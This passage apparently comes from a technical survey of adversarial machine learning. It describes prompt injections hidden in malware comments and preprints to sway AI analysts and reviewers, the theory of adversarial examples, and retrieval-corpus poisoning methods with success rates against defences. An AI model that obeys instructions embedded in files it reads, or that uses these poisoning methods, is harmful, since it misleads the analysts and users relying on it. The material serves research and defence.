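Hidden instructions appeared early in job applications and on personal web pages. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) mentions résumés with hidden instructions meant to trick systems that sort applicants. Schneier thinks the first example dates from early 2023, when Mark Riedl got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to identify him as an expert on time travel.

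### Malware that addresses AI tools

Malware authors have long used encryption and other tricks to make their programs hard to analyse. Some now also add text aimed at the language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes four malware families that do this. Talos collected 84 samples from these families between January 2025 and July 2026.

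The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment addressed to AI tools that calls the script harmless and gives it a false purpose. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL.

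In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs, but this does not show how often the malware has fooled analysts' tools in practice. Even so, adding a comment takes almost no effort, so attackers have little reason not to do it.

A defender can reduce the risk by analysing a file more than once. Suppose a tool runs the model three times and raises an alarm if any run labels the file malicious. If the runs were independent, a technique that succeeds 35 per cent of the time would get past all three in 0.35³ ≈ 4 per cent of cases. But the same text may fool the same model repeatedly, so the real figure would probably be higher.

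Fetterman points out that the instructions must be in plain text for a model to read them, so defenders can always detect them. Talos searches for such text to identify this kind of malware. The report advises defenders to keep using AI tools, but to design them to treat any text in a sample as evidence and never as an order. A comment that calls a file harmless is then evidence only that someone put it there, which is itself a reason for suspicion.

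### Hidden messages to peer reviewers

In July 2025 reporters for Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) containing hidden instructions for AI tools to give a favourable review or not mention weaknesses. The authors hid the instructions from human readers with white lettering or a tiny font, according to Smithsonian magazine. A reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot would pass on the hidden text without seeing it. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports that the authors came from 14 universities in eight countries and that most of the papers were in computer science.

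Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 such papers and sorted the instructions into four types, from simple requests for praise to detailed schemes for evaluating the paper. As with the malware comments, many researchers appeared to have copied the same English text from one another, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*.

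One author decided that the practice was wrong and withdrew the paper. Another defended it as protection against "lazy reviewers" who should not have been using AI. That defence is hard to accept when the text asks for praise, because a trap for reviewers only needs to leave a recognisable mark in the review. Lin analyses the practice as a new form of research misconduct.

It is uncertain how much the hidden text helped these authors. Cursor called the technique effective in a headline, but Academica cites a report in *Nature* that it was unclear how often AI reviewers act on such instructions. A fair test would have the same model review each paper many times, with and without the hidden text, and compare the scores. Without that comparison, a good review could mean that the model would have rated the paper highly anyway. Talos's 35 per cent can't be used to estimate the effect on reviews,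 because analysing malware is a different task from judging a paper.

The organisers of the 40th NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used the same weakness to catch reviewers who misused language models. They put invisible instructions in the papers sent out for review, telling language models to use telltale phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* says that the method is effective but drew criticism on social media, and that some people think it erodes trust. A model may ignore the instruction, or a reviewer may delete the phrase, so its absence does not show that a person wrote the review.

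### What an attack costs

The attackers in these cases used blurred logos, wigs and copied comments. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal, and that researchers measure cost badly. Researchers studying black-box attacks usually count queries, but a person's time may cost more than the queries.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. Among the leading teams, the winner used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about the field. The extra 288 queries would have cost about 70 cents at the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for image recognition, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and a phisher would probably pay that to finish sooner.

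Researchers rarely take such costs into account. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote a practitioner who said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common trait, not optimising an adversarial example.

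Real systems also give an attacker less information than a model queried on its own. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. It combines the results of several layers and does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer blocked a message or whether machine learning was involved. HopSkipJump and similar attacks need a clear answer to every query.

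Network intrusion detectors present the same difficulty. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or query it freely, and many features of network traffic cannot change independently. The paper repeats a claim from Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it does not report a new search.

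### Attacks that nobody reports

The phishing study was least likely to find the most successful attacks, because its pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. A page optimised well enough for the detector to pass it with confidence would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)". They call for research into forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

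Other records have similar gaps. An incident database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and ID.me could count only the attempts it detected. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) covers messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were then recognised and reported by their recipients. It therefore omits any message that fooled both the filters and its recipient.

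Surveys can uncover some attacks that never become public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and found that evasion and poisoning happen in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. Some respondents dismissed particular attacks because the way they used their models made those attacks infeasible. Interviews with practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) also produced evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. But surveys and interviews depend on what people have noticed, and only about 29 per cent of respondents to Grosse's survey reported any knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

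## Why small changes can flip a label

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples but have not agreed on one. Any explanation must account for why almost every correctly classified image lies very close to a misclassified one. A good explanation should also account for transfer, since two separately trained networks have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Several explanations may be true at once because they concern different things: the network's response to its input, the geometry of the data, the patterns in the training images, and how the network stores what it has learned.

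### Local linearity

FGSM is based on the idea that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so thousands of faint pixel changes can add up to a large shift in the scores. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity, which would confine them to tiny, isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two explanations by shifting an image of a handwritten digit along the FGSM direction and varying the size of the shift, ε. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

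If linearity causes these confident mistakes, a less linear model should not make them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives high confidence only to inputs close to a pattern it has learned. FGSM still made it mislabel 55.4 per cent of digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. However, RBF networks perform poorly when inputs vary in ordinary ways.

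The success of PGD is evidence against a purely linear account. On a linear model, one large step would work as well as many small ones, but iterated attacks reach a chosen label far more often than single-step FGSM does. Linearity explains why following the gradient works well near the original image, but the model's curvature farther away also matters.

### High-dimensional geometry

The geometry of high-dimensional space alone might put an error close to every input, even for a classifier that is almost always right. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their points lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to predict which sphere each point came from.

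After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They then proved that no classifier with a given error rate can do much better on this data. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

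Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 2.33 / 22.4 ≈ 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 4.75 / 22.4 ≈ 0.21. The reason is that almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole has to reach nearly that far.

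Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

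U measures how concentrated the class is. If its images were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be 99.97 per cent. But if the class occupied less than about one part in 3,400 of the space, U would be above 3,400 and there would be no guarantee at ε = 1. Photographs of cats surely occupy far less than that, since nearly all possible images look like noise. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

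Other evidence suggests that geometry does not force real classifiers to be as fragile as they are. A simpler network, whose structure suited the spheres, learned a perfect boundary from the same 50 million points, so it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method can classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest number of points. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network's errors were at an average distance of only 1.3, even though its error rate was lower, at 0.7 per cent.

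### Patterns that people do not notice

A third explanation is that networks react to some of these faint changes because similar patterns help to predict the label in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from the image, such as a measure of how furry the subject looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn useful features whether or not they are robust.

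To test this, they built a training set in which only the non-robust features matched the labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Run a targeted attack on an ordinary network, changing the image slightly until the network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image under the label "cat". A person would see a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

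In one version they chose the new label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with broader categories.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
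| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned the visible shapes would call a clean photograph of a dog a "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The trained network's ability to recognise real dogs must therefore have come from the faint changes the attack added to images of other animals and objects. With random labels, some of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack had altered slightly, and Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind in a reply.

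Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite training set, keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy under attack, which suggests that the data can cause the vulnerability.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not exploit useful features, and a network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make ordinary networks vulnerable, but they allow for other causes.

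Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful these features are. They trained networks on similar sets of images by three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary images gave with every method, while non-robust features gave as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had little robustness against AutoAttack under an L∞ budget, which weakens the second experiment. The first experiment's result still holds because it concerns classifiers trained with labels, which do learn the shortcuts.

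### Interference between stored features

The work on non-robust features concerns patterns in the images, while more recent work examines how a network stores them. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. On ordinary inputs, the overlaps cause little interference because few features are active at once.

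An attacker can combine small amounts of interference from many features. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.2 raises the reading for "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, even though nothing in the image looks more like a cat. The change would look like noise to a person because the 50 features don't need to have anything in common.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in small networks whose task had an exact answer. Each input held separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and count only real mistakes. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no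 adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions score about 0).

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made small networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from full-size image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's overlapping features, and these reconstructed the layers of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, but FGSM images activated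 barely more than clean ones.

Interference may explain only part of the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared each attack's effects on the other labels with the effects predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so something else must have caused most of the pattern in their effects. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

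### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from all the images that a network would confidently put in a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class and define it as

every possible image x for which p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise.

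They measure the dimension of the set in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variance λ of the samples along each of their D principal directions:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If three directions have equal variance, the ratio is 3. If their variances are 9, 1 and 0, the ratio is 100/82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The measure underestimates high dimensions, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

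A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. The table gives approximate dimensions for a single class.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 10 | 20 |
| Ordinary network (0% robust accuracy) | 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's main illustration compares the network's 3,060 dimensions with roughly 20 for natural images, but those figures come from different measures. The gap is still very large when using either measure for both. The gap also appears in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The images that CLIP matched strongly with a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as those it matched with "a photo of a bedroom".

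Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog will almost inevitably be close to it. They illustrate this with randomly placed ellipsoids in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. Even the shorter distance, √50 ≈ 7, is four times the largest L2 change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, which is about 1.7. The ellipsoids therefore show the trend but don't explain why such small attacks work. In real networks, the measured distance falls almost to zero as the dimension rises.

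If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller dimensions, and random images should lie further from their sets. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to more than 70 per cent. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like horses, dogs or deer.

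These correlations fit the explanation but don't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network, and it could reduce the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately. The measurement method may also contribute to the correlations. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a slight change is enough to make a network classify each noise image as a cat, the samples will have a high dimension for that reason alone. Robust networks are also less confident, typically giving 60 to 70 per cent to correctly classified photographs, so a threshold of 90 per cent is harder for them to reach.

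One network had a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, although the participation ratios of its classes, a measure of their dimension, were about 1,400 to 3,000. A network can therefore be considerably robust even when the dimension of its classes is far from that of natural images. A stronger test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

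### Why adversarial examples transfer

Under the linear account, separately trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same task, so changing an input in the same direction leads them all to the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier digits that had been altered to fool a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For an RBF network and the deep network, the figure was only 54.3 per cent. Targeted attacks on photographs transfer between models much less reliably, so the resemblance must be weaker for harder tasks.

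If non-robust features cause the errors, attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images from their fixed-rule experiment. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. Nakkiran's examples also support this explanation, since they neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful. But Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods, such as learning from labels and filling in hidden parts of a picture.

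Superposition provides a more detailed mechanism. A network tends to keep features apart if they often occur together, so correlations in the data affect which features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues varied these correlations while training pairs of small networks from different random starting weights. With no correlations, the two networks arranged their features differently and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33 per cent did. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks had to arrange their features almost identically, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account that the data determine what two networks have in common.

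The geometric explanations explain less here, because a theorem about the distance to the nearest error does not give its direction. Two networks could each have an error close to the same photograph but on opposite sides of it. The same is true of sets with thousands of dimensions.

### Whether people are fooled too

People who have time to look at a slightly altered photograph normally still recognise its original subject, but they can make more mistakes when they see it only briefly. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and asked people to choose between two labels. The changes, which the team had designed to fool many neural networks, made people choose the wrong label more often.

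People can also share some of a network's associations. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people agreed, well above chance, with machines' labels for two kinds of adversarial image. But someone may see why a pattern suggests a bus without believing it is a picture of one.

Robust networks seemed closer to human vision. Images optimised to change a robust network's response can also change people's judgements, and in a 2020 experiment with small images, people tended to agree with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, comparing robust networks with each other.

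Researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched for images that one would confidently label, say, "lion" and the other "race car". The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like forms rather than just noise. The images were entirely new, not slightly altered photographs. The researchers selected 1,008 of them and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with no time limit. Ten people judged each image.

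On images aimed at a particular network, that network predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority choice among the other people who saw the same image predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks predicted their choice about 50 per cent of the time.

The design explains part of this result. The two networks always chose opposite labels, so each human choice matched exactly one of them, and their scores had to average 50 per cent. The matches could still have divided unevenly. If one network had classified the images much as people do, it could have scored about 86 per cent while the others scored less, but none of the four stood out.

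Images aimed at other networks give a fairer measure of how often a network ordinarily agrees with people. On these images, the four networks matched people's choices 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Among the 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that more robust networks agreed better with people.

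Robust networks share some of people's judgements, but making them more robust by the usual measure may not make their judgements more like people's. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same label for images that differ only slightly from a training photograph. It doesn't directly teach the network how to label images that differ more, even though people still largely agree on what those images show.

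## How a planted document sets a retrieval system's answer

In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes an input that they submit to a model. Retrieval systems also read documents that they fetch from a collection, such as Wikipedia, the web or a company's files, before answering a question. An attacker who can add a document to that collection may be able to choose the answer that other people receive.

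### From a question to an answer

Most papers call this kind of system retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It has a collection of passages, a retriever that ranks them and a language model that writes the answer. It works in four steps:

1. Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into short passages, often of about 100 words. An encoder, like those that vision-language models use for images, turns each passage into a vector.
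2. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length.
3. The retriever gives each passage d a similarity score for the question q, often s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d), where E(q) and E(d) are the two vectors. It multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. It then fetches the k passages with the highest scores.
4. The language model receives the question, the k passages and an instruction to answer from them.

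Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened. The correct year is 1931, but an attacker has planted one passage to make the system answer 1947. Suppose also that the vectors have only two numbers and that the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, gives 1947 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.94 |
| Report of the opening, gives 1931 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.92 |
| History of the town, gives 1931 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 |
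| Account of later repairs, gives no opening year | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.60 |

With k = 3, the planted passage replaces the account of the repairs. The model reads one passage that supports 1947 and two that support 1931, so it may still answer correctly. The planted passage needed only a score above 0.60 to be retrieved. With k = 1, it would have needed a score above 0.92, but the model would then have seen no other evidence. An attacker who planted three passages with scores above 0.92 would fill all three places.

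### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, consider an attacker who can add passages but cannot read the collection or query the language model. The attacker chooses a question q and a false answer a. A planted passage p should then meet two conditions:

- Retrieval: s(q, p) is among the k highest scores for q.
- Generation: G(q, {p}) = a, where G(q, {p}) is the model's answer when p is the only passage it reads.

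The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would score very highly but give the model no answer, while a persuasive false report might be worded too differently from the question for the retriever to find it.

The second condition is also a simplification, because the model normally reads p alongside other passages. In the bridge example, it might answer 1947 from the planted passage alone and 1931 from all three. What the attacker really wants is to choose a set of planted passages P that maximises the share of target questions for which

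G(q, the top k passages of C ∪ P) = a,

where C is the honest collection. Testing each passage alone is easier, since it requires no knowledge of C.

### Evasion or poisoning

The attack is evasion in that the attacker changes only the text the retriever and the language model process at answer time, not their weights. Some versions use HotFlip, a token-replacement method for fooling text classifiers, to raise a passage's similarity score. Researchers still call the attack corpus poisoning, because the attacker changes a stored collection before anyone asks the question.

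"Evasion" and "poisoning" each describe an aspect of the attack that matters for defence. The term "evasion" fits because the training was sound. Deleting the planted passage restores the old answer at once, whereas a model that has learned from poisoned training data needs retraining. The attack also resembles poisoning, since the user's question is innocent and the planted passage can affect everyone who asks until someone removes it. Checking questions therefore cannot reveal the attack.

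Planting a document also differs from most attacks on classifiers, which work because the model responds to something in the input that a person does not see. With a planted document, the model may interpret the passages correctly, and a person who had only those passages might give the same wrong answer.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, distinguishes corpus poisoning from two other uses of planted documents. In prompt injection, the document carries an instruction instead of misleading evidence. In a backdoor attack, the document takes effect only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word in the question.

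### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues built each planted passage from two parts. The first part makes the passage resemble the question so that the system retrieves it. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself, while one who knows the retriever's weights can optimise this part with HotFlip. The second part is a short text, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model reading only this text gives that answer, and tries again if it does not. On average this took about two queries or fewer on two of the three datasets and 2.7 on the third.

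The team planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset. The collections held 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS MARCO. The retriever fetched five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 used them to answer. The table shows the share of planted passages that the retriever fetched, followed by the attack success rate, for an attacker without access to the retriever.

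| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| The false report only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73%, 62% | 99%, 93% | 75%, 71% |
| Both parts | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

Retrieval alone rarely produces the chosen answer (first row). A false report often needs help to be retrieved (second row), though not on HotpotQA, where it already resembled the question closely enough. Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference to the success rate. The attack also succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and it changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

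However, the attacker planted as many passages as the retriever fetched. On Natural Questions, 96 per cent of the passages that the model read were planted, so it usually had no genuine ones to compare them with. The success rates therefore show how easily an attacker can fill the results with planted passages, more than how a model answers when passages conflict.

### One document for both conditions

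Later attacks often plant only one document per question. A single document is harder to notice than several, but it usually has to compete with genuine passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adopts this limit, as does *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, which also targets complex questions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, start with a single PoisonedRAG passage and add a string of 32 tokens. They choose these tokens with gradients from the retriever and the language model together, so that a change that helps with one condition doesn't undo the other. The two models divide text into different tokens, so the method first converts the retriever's gradients to the language model's tokens, partly by way of single characters. It then combines them as

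(1 − α) · (generation gradient) + α · (retrieval gradient),

where the weight α depends on how far the planted passage's score is from that of the best honest one.

The table gives success rates with five fetched passages, first for Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and then for Qwen2 (7 billion). LIAR is an earlier attack that optimises for the retriever and the language model in turn.

| Planted passage | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
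|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 51%, 49% | 50%, 34% | 59%, 60% |
| LIAR | 89%, 95% | 89%, 86% | 92%, 98% |
| Joint-GCG | 94%, 96% | 92%, 95% | 97%, 99% |

Most of the gain over the starting text does not depend on the retriever's gradients. Optimising for the language model alone gave success rates of 90 and 91 per cent on MS MARCO, 72 and 70 per cent on Natural Questions, and 90 and 97 per cent on HotpotQA. Including the retriever helped most on Natural Questions, where the retriever otherwise fetched only 72 per cent of the planted passages. Optimising for both models jointly instead of in turn added 1 to 9 percentage points. LIAR and Joint-GCG both assume that the attacker has the weights of the retriever and the language model, and Joint-GCG also uses the real passages fetched for the question. When Wang and colleagues replaced those passages with ones invented by a language model,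 success on MS MARCO fell to 62 and 58 per cent, not far above the rates for the starting text.

The added tokens were also fragile. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters a small share of the characters, cut the attack's success rate on MS MARCO from 94 to 53 per cent for Llama 3 and from 96 to 56 per cent for Qwen2. Passages optimised for one of these models succeeded 41 per cent of the time when tried on the other with a different retriever. Against GPT-4o, optimisation raised the success rate by only about 2 percentage points.

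*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) adds a third objective, that the document should read naturally. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each token from those before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. Strings optimised by gradient tend to have far higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can detect them.

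SilentRetrieval starts from an honest passage on the topic and changes several tokens at a time to maximise

s(q, d) − λ · max(0, perplexity of d − 50).

The penalty, with weight λ = 0.1, applies only when perplexity exceeds 50, and about 95 per cent of genuine passages fall below that level. A language model then adds a sentence that makes the false claim in the style of the passage. The first stage prepares the passage for this addition. Without that preparation, the new sentence changed the vector so much that only 38.2 per cent of documents still reached the top ten.

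Qian re-ran earlier attacks under the same conditions, with one document per question, 361,000 passages from Natural Questions, and Llama 2 (7 billion weights) as the language model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

| Attack | In the top ten | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 413 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32 |

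Honest passages had an average perplexity of 28. Ten annotators flagged 14.7 per cent of SilentRetrieval's documents as suspicious, 56.7 per cent of PoisonedRAG's, and 7.3 per cent of honest ones. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between SilentRetrieval and honest text was not statistically significant, but a larger study might find a significant difference.

PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97 to 48.2 per cent mostly because the test changed. Qian allowed one planted document instead of five and used a stricter judge. Zou and colleagues had counted any answer that contained the false one, which could include an answer that mentioned the claim only to reject it. But Qian's judge still counted 21.3 per cent of answers as successes when the planted passage contained no false claim, so the false claims caused only part of the 57.5 per cent.

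### Evidence spread over several passages

An attacker who plants several versions of the same false report risks detection, because their vectors tend to be similar and some filters look for such clusters. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore plan five passages as a set. Four support the false answer in different styles and with different reasons, within a limit on how many words they share. The fifth casts doubt on the kind of evidence that supports the correct answer, then reports a later check that favours the false one. Another language model verifies that each passage supports the false answer on its own.

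The test compared Divide and Doubt with PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with five planted and five fetched passages. An attack counted as successful only if the model's response contained the false answer and not the correct one. The table gives average success rates across three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion weights, for an attacker without access to the retriever. Each cell lists PoisonedRAG first and Divide and Doubt second.

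| Defence | What it does | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90%, 91% | 90%, 88% |
| InstructRAG | has the model reason about which passages help | 79%, 81% | 76%, 84% |
| TrustRAG | removes clusters of similar passages | 2%, 29% | 4%, 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | removes clusters and checks for conflicts | 2%, 26% | 4%, 19% |
| RAGuard | removes passages that are unusually hard to predict or too similar to the question | 6%, 64% | 58%, 81% |
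| RobustRAG | answers from separate passages, then combines the answers | 68%, 70% | 50%, 45% |
| Astute RAG | compares the passages with the model's own knowledge | 48%, 63% | 32%, 38% |
| ReliabilityRAG | keeps passages that agree with one another | 93%, 92% | 92%, 91% |
| RAGDefender | groups passages by similarity | 92%, 91% | 82%, 83% |

Spreading the evidence across passages made the attack much more successful against filters that look for similarity, but made no difference when there was no defence. When the limits on shared words were removed in a test on one model, success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 43.6 to 26.5 per cent, while success without a defence rose slightly. This confirmed that the passages had evaded the filters because they shared few words. Using one of the five passages to cast doubt, instead of giving all five the same role, raised the success rate by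 about 7 percentage points on average. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still stopped most attacks. On HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the retriever's weights succeeded against them 36 and 38 per cent of the time, respectively.

The proofs behind RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG assume that only a limited number of the fetched passages are corrupt, so the high figures for these defences do not refute the proofs. In a related test on HotpotQA, the retriever fetched about 98 per cent of the planted passages. Nearly all five places therefore held false evidence, and a vote cannot recover the truth when all five passages are planted.

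### Damage at retrieval alone

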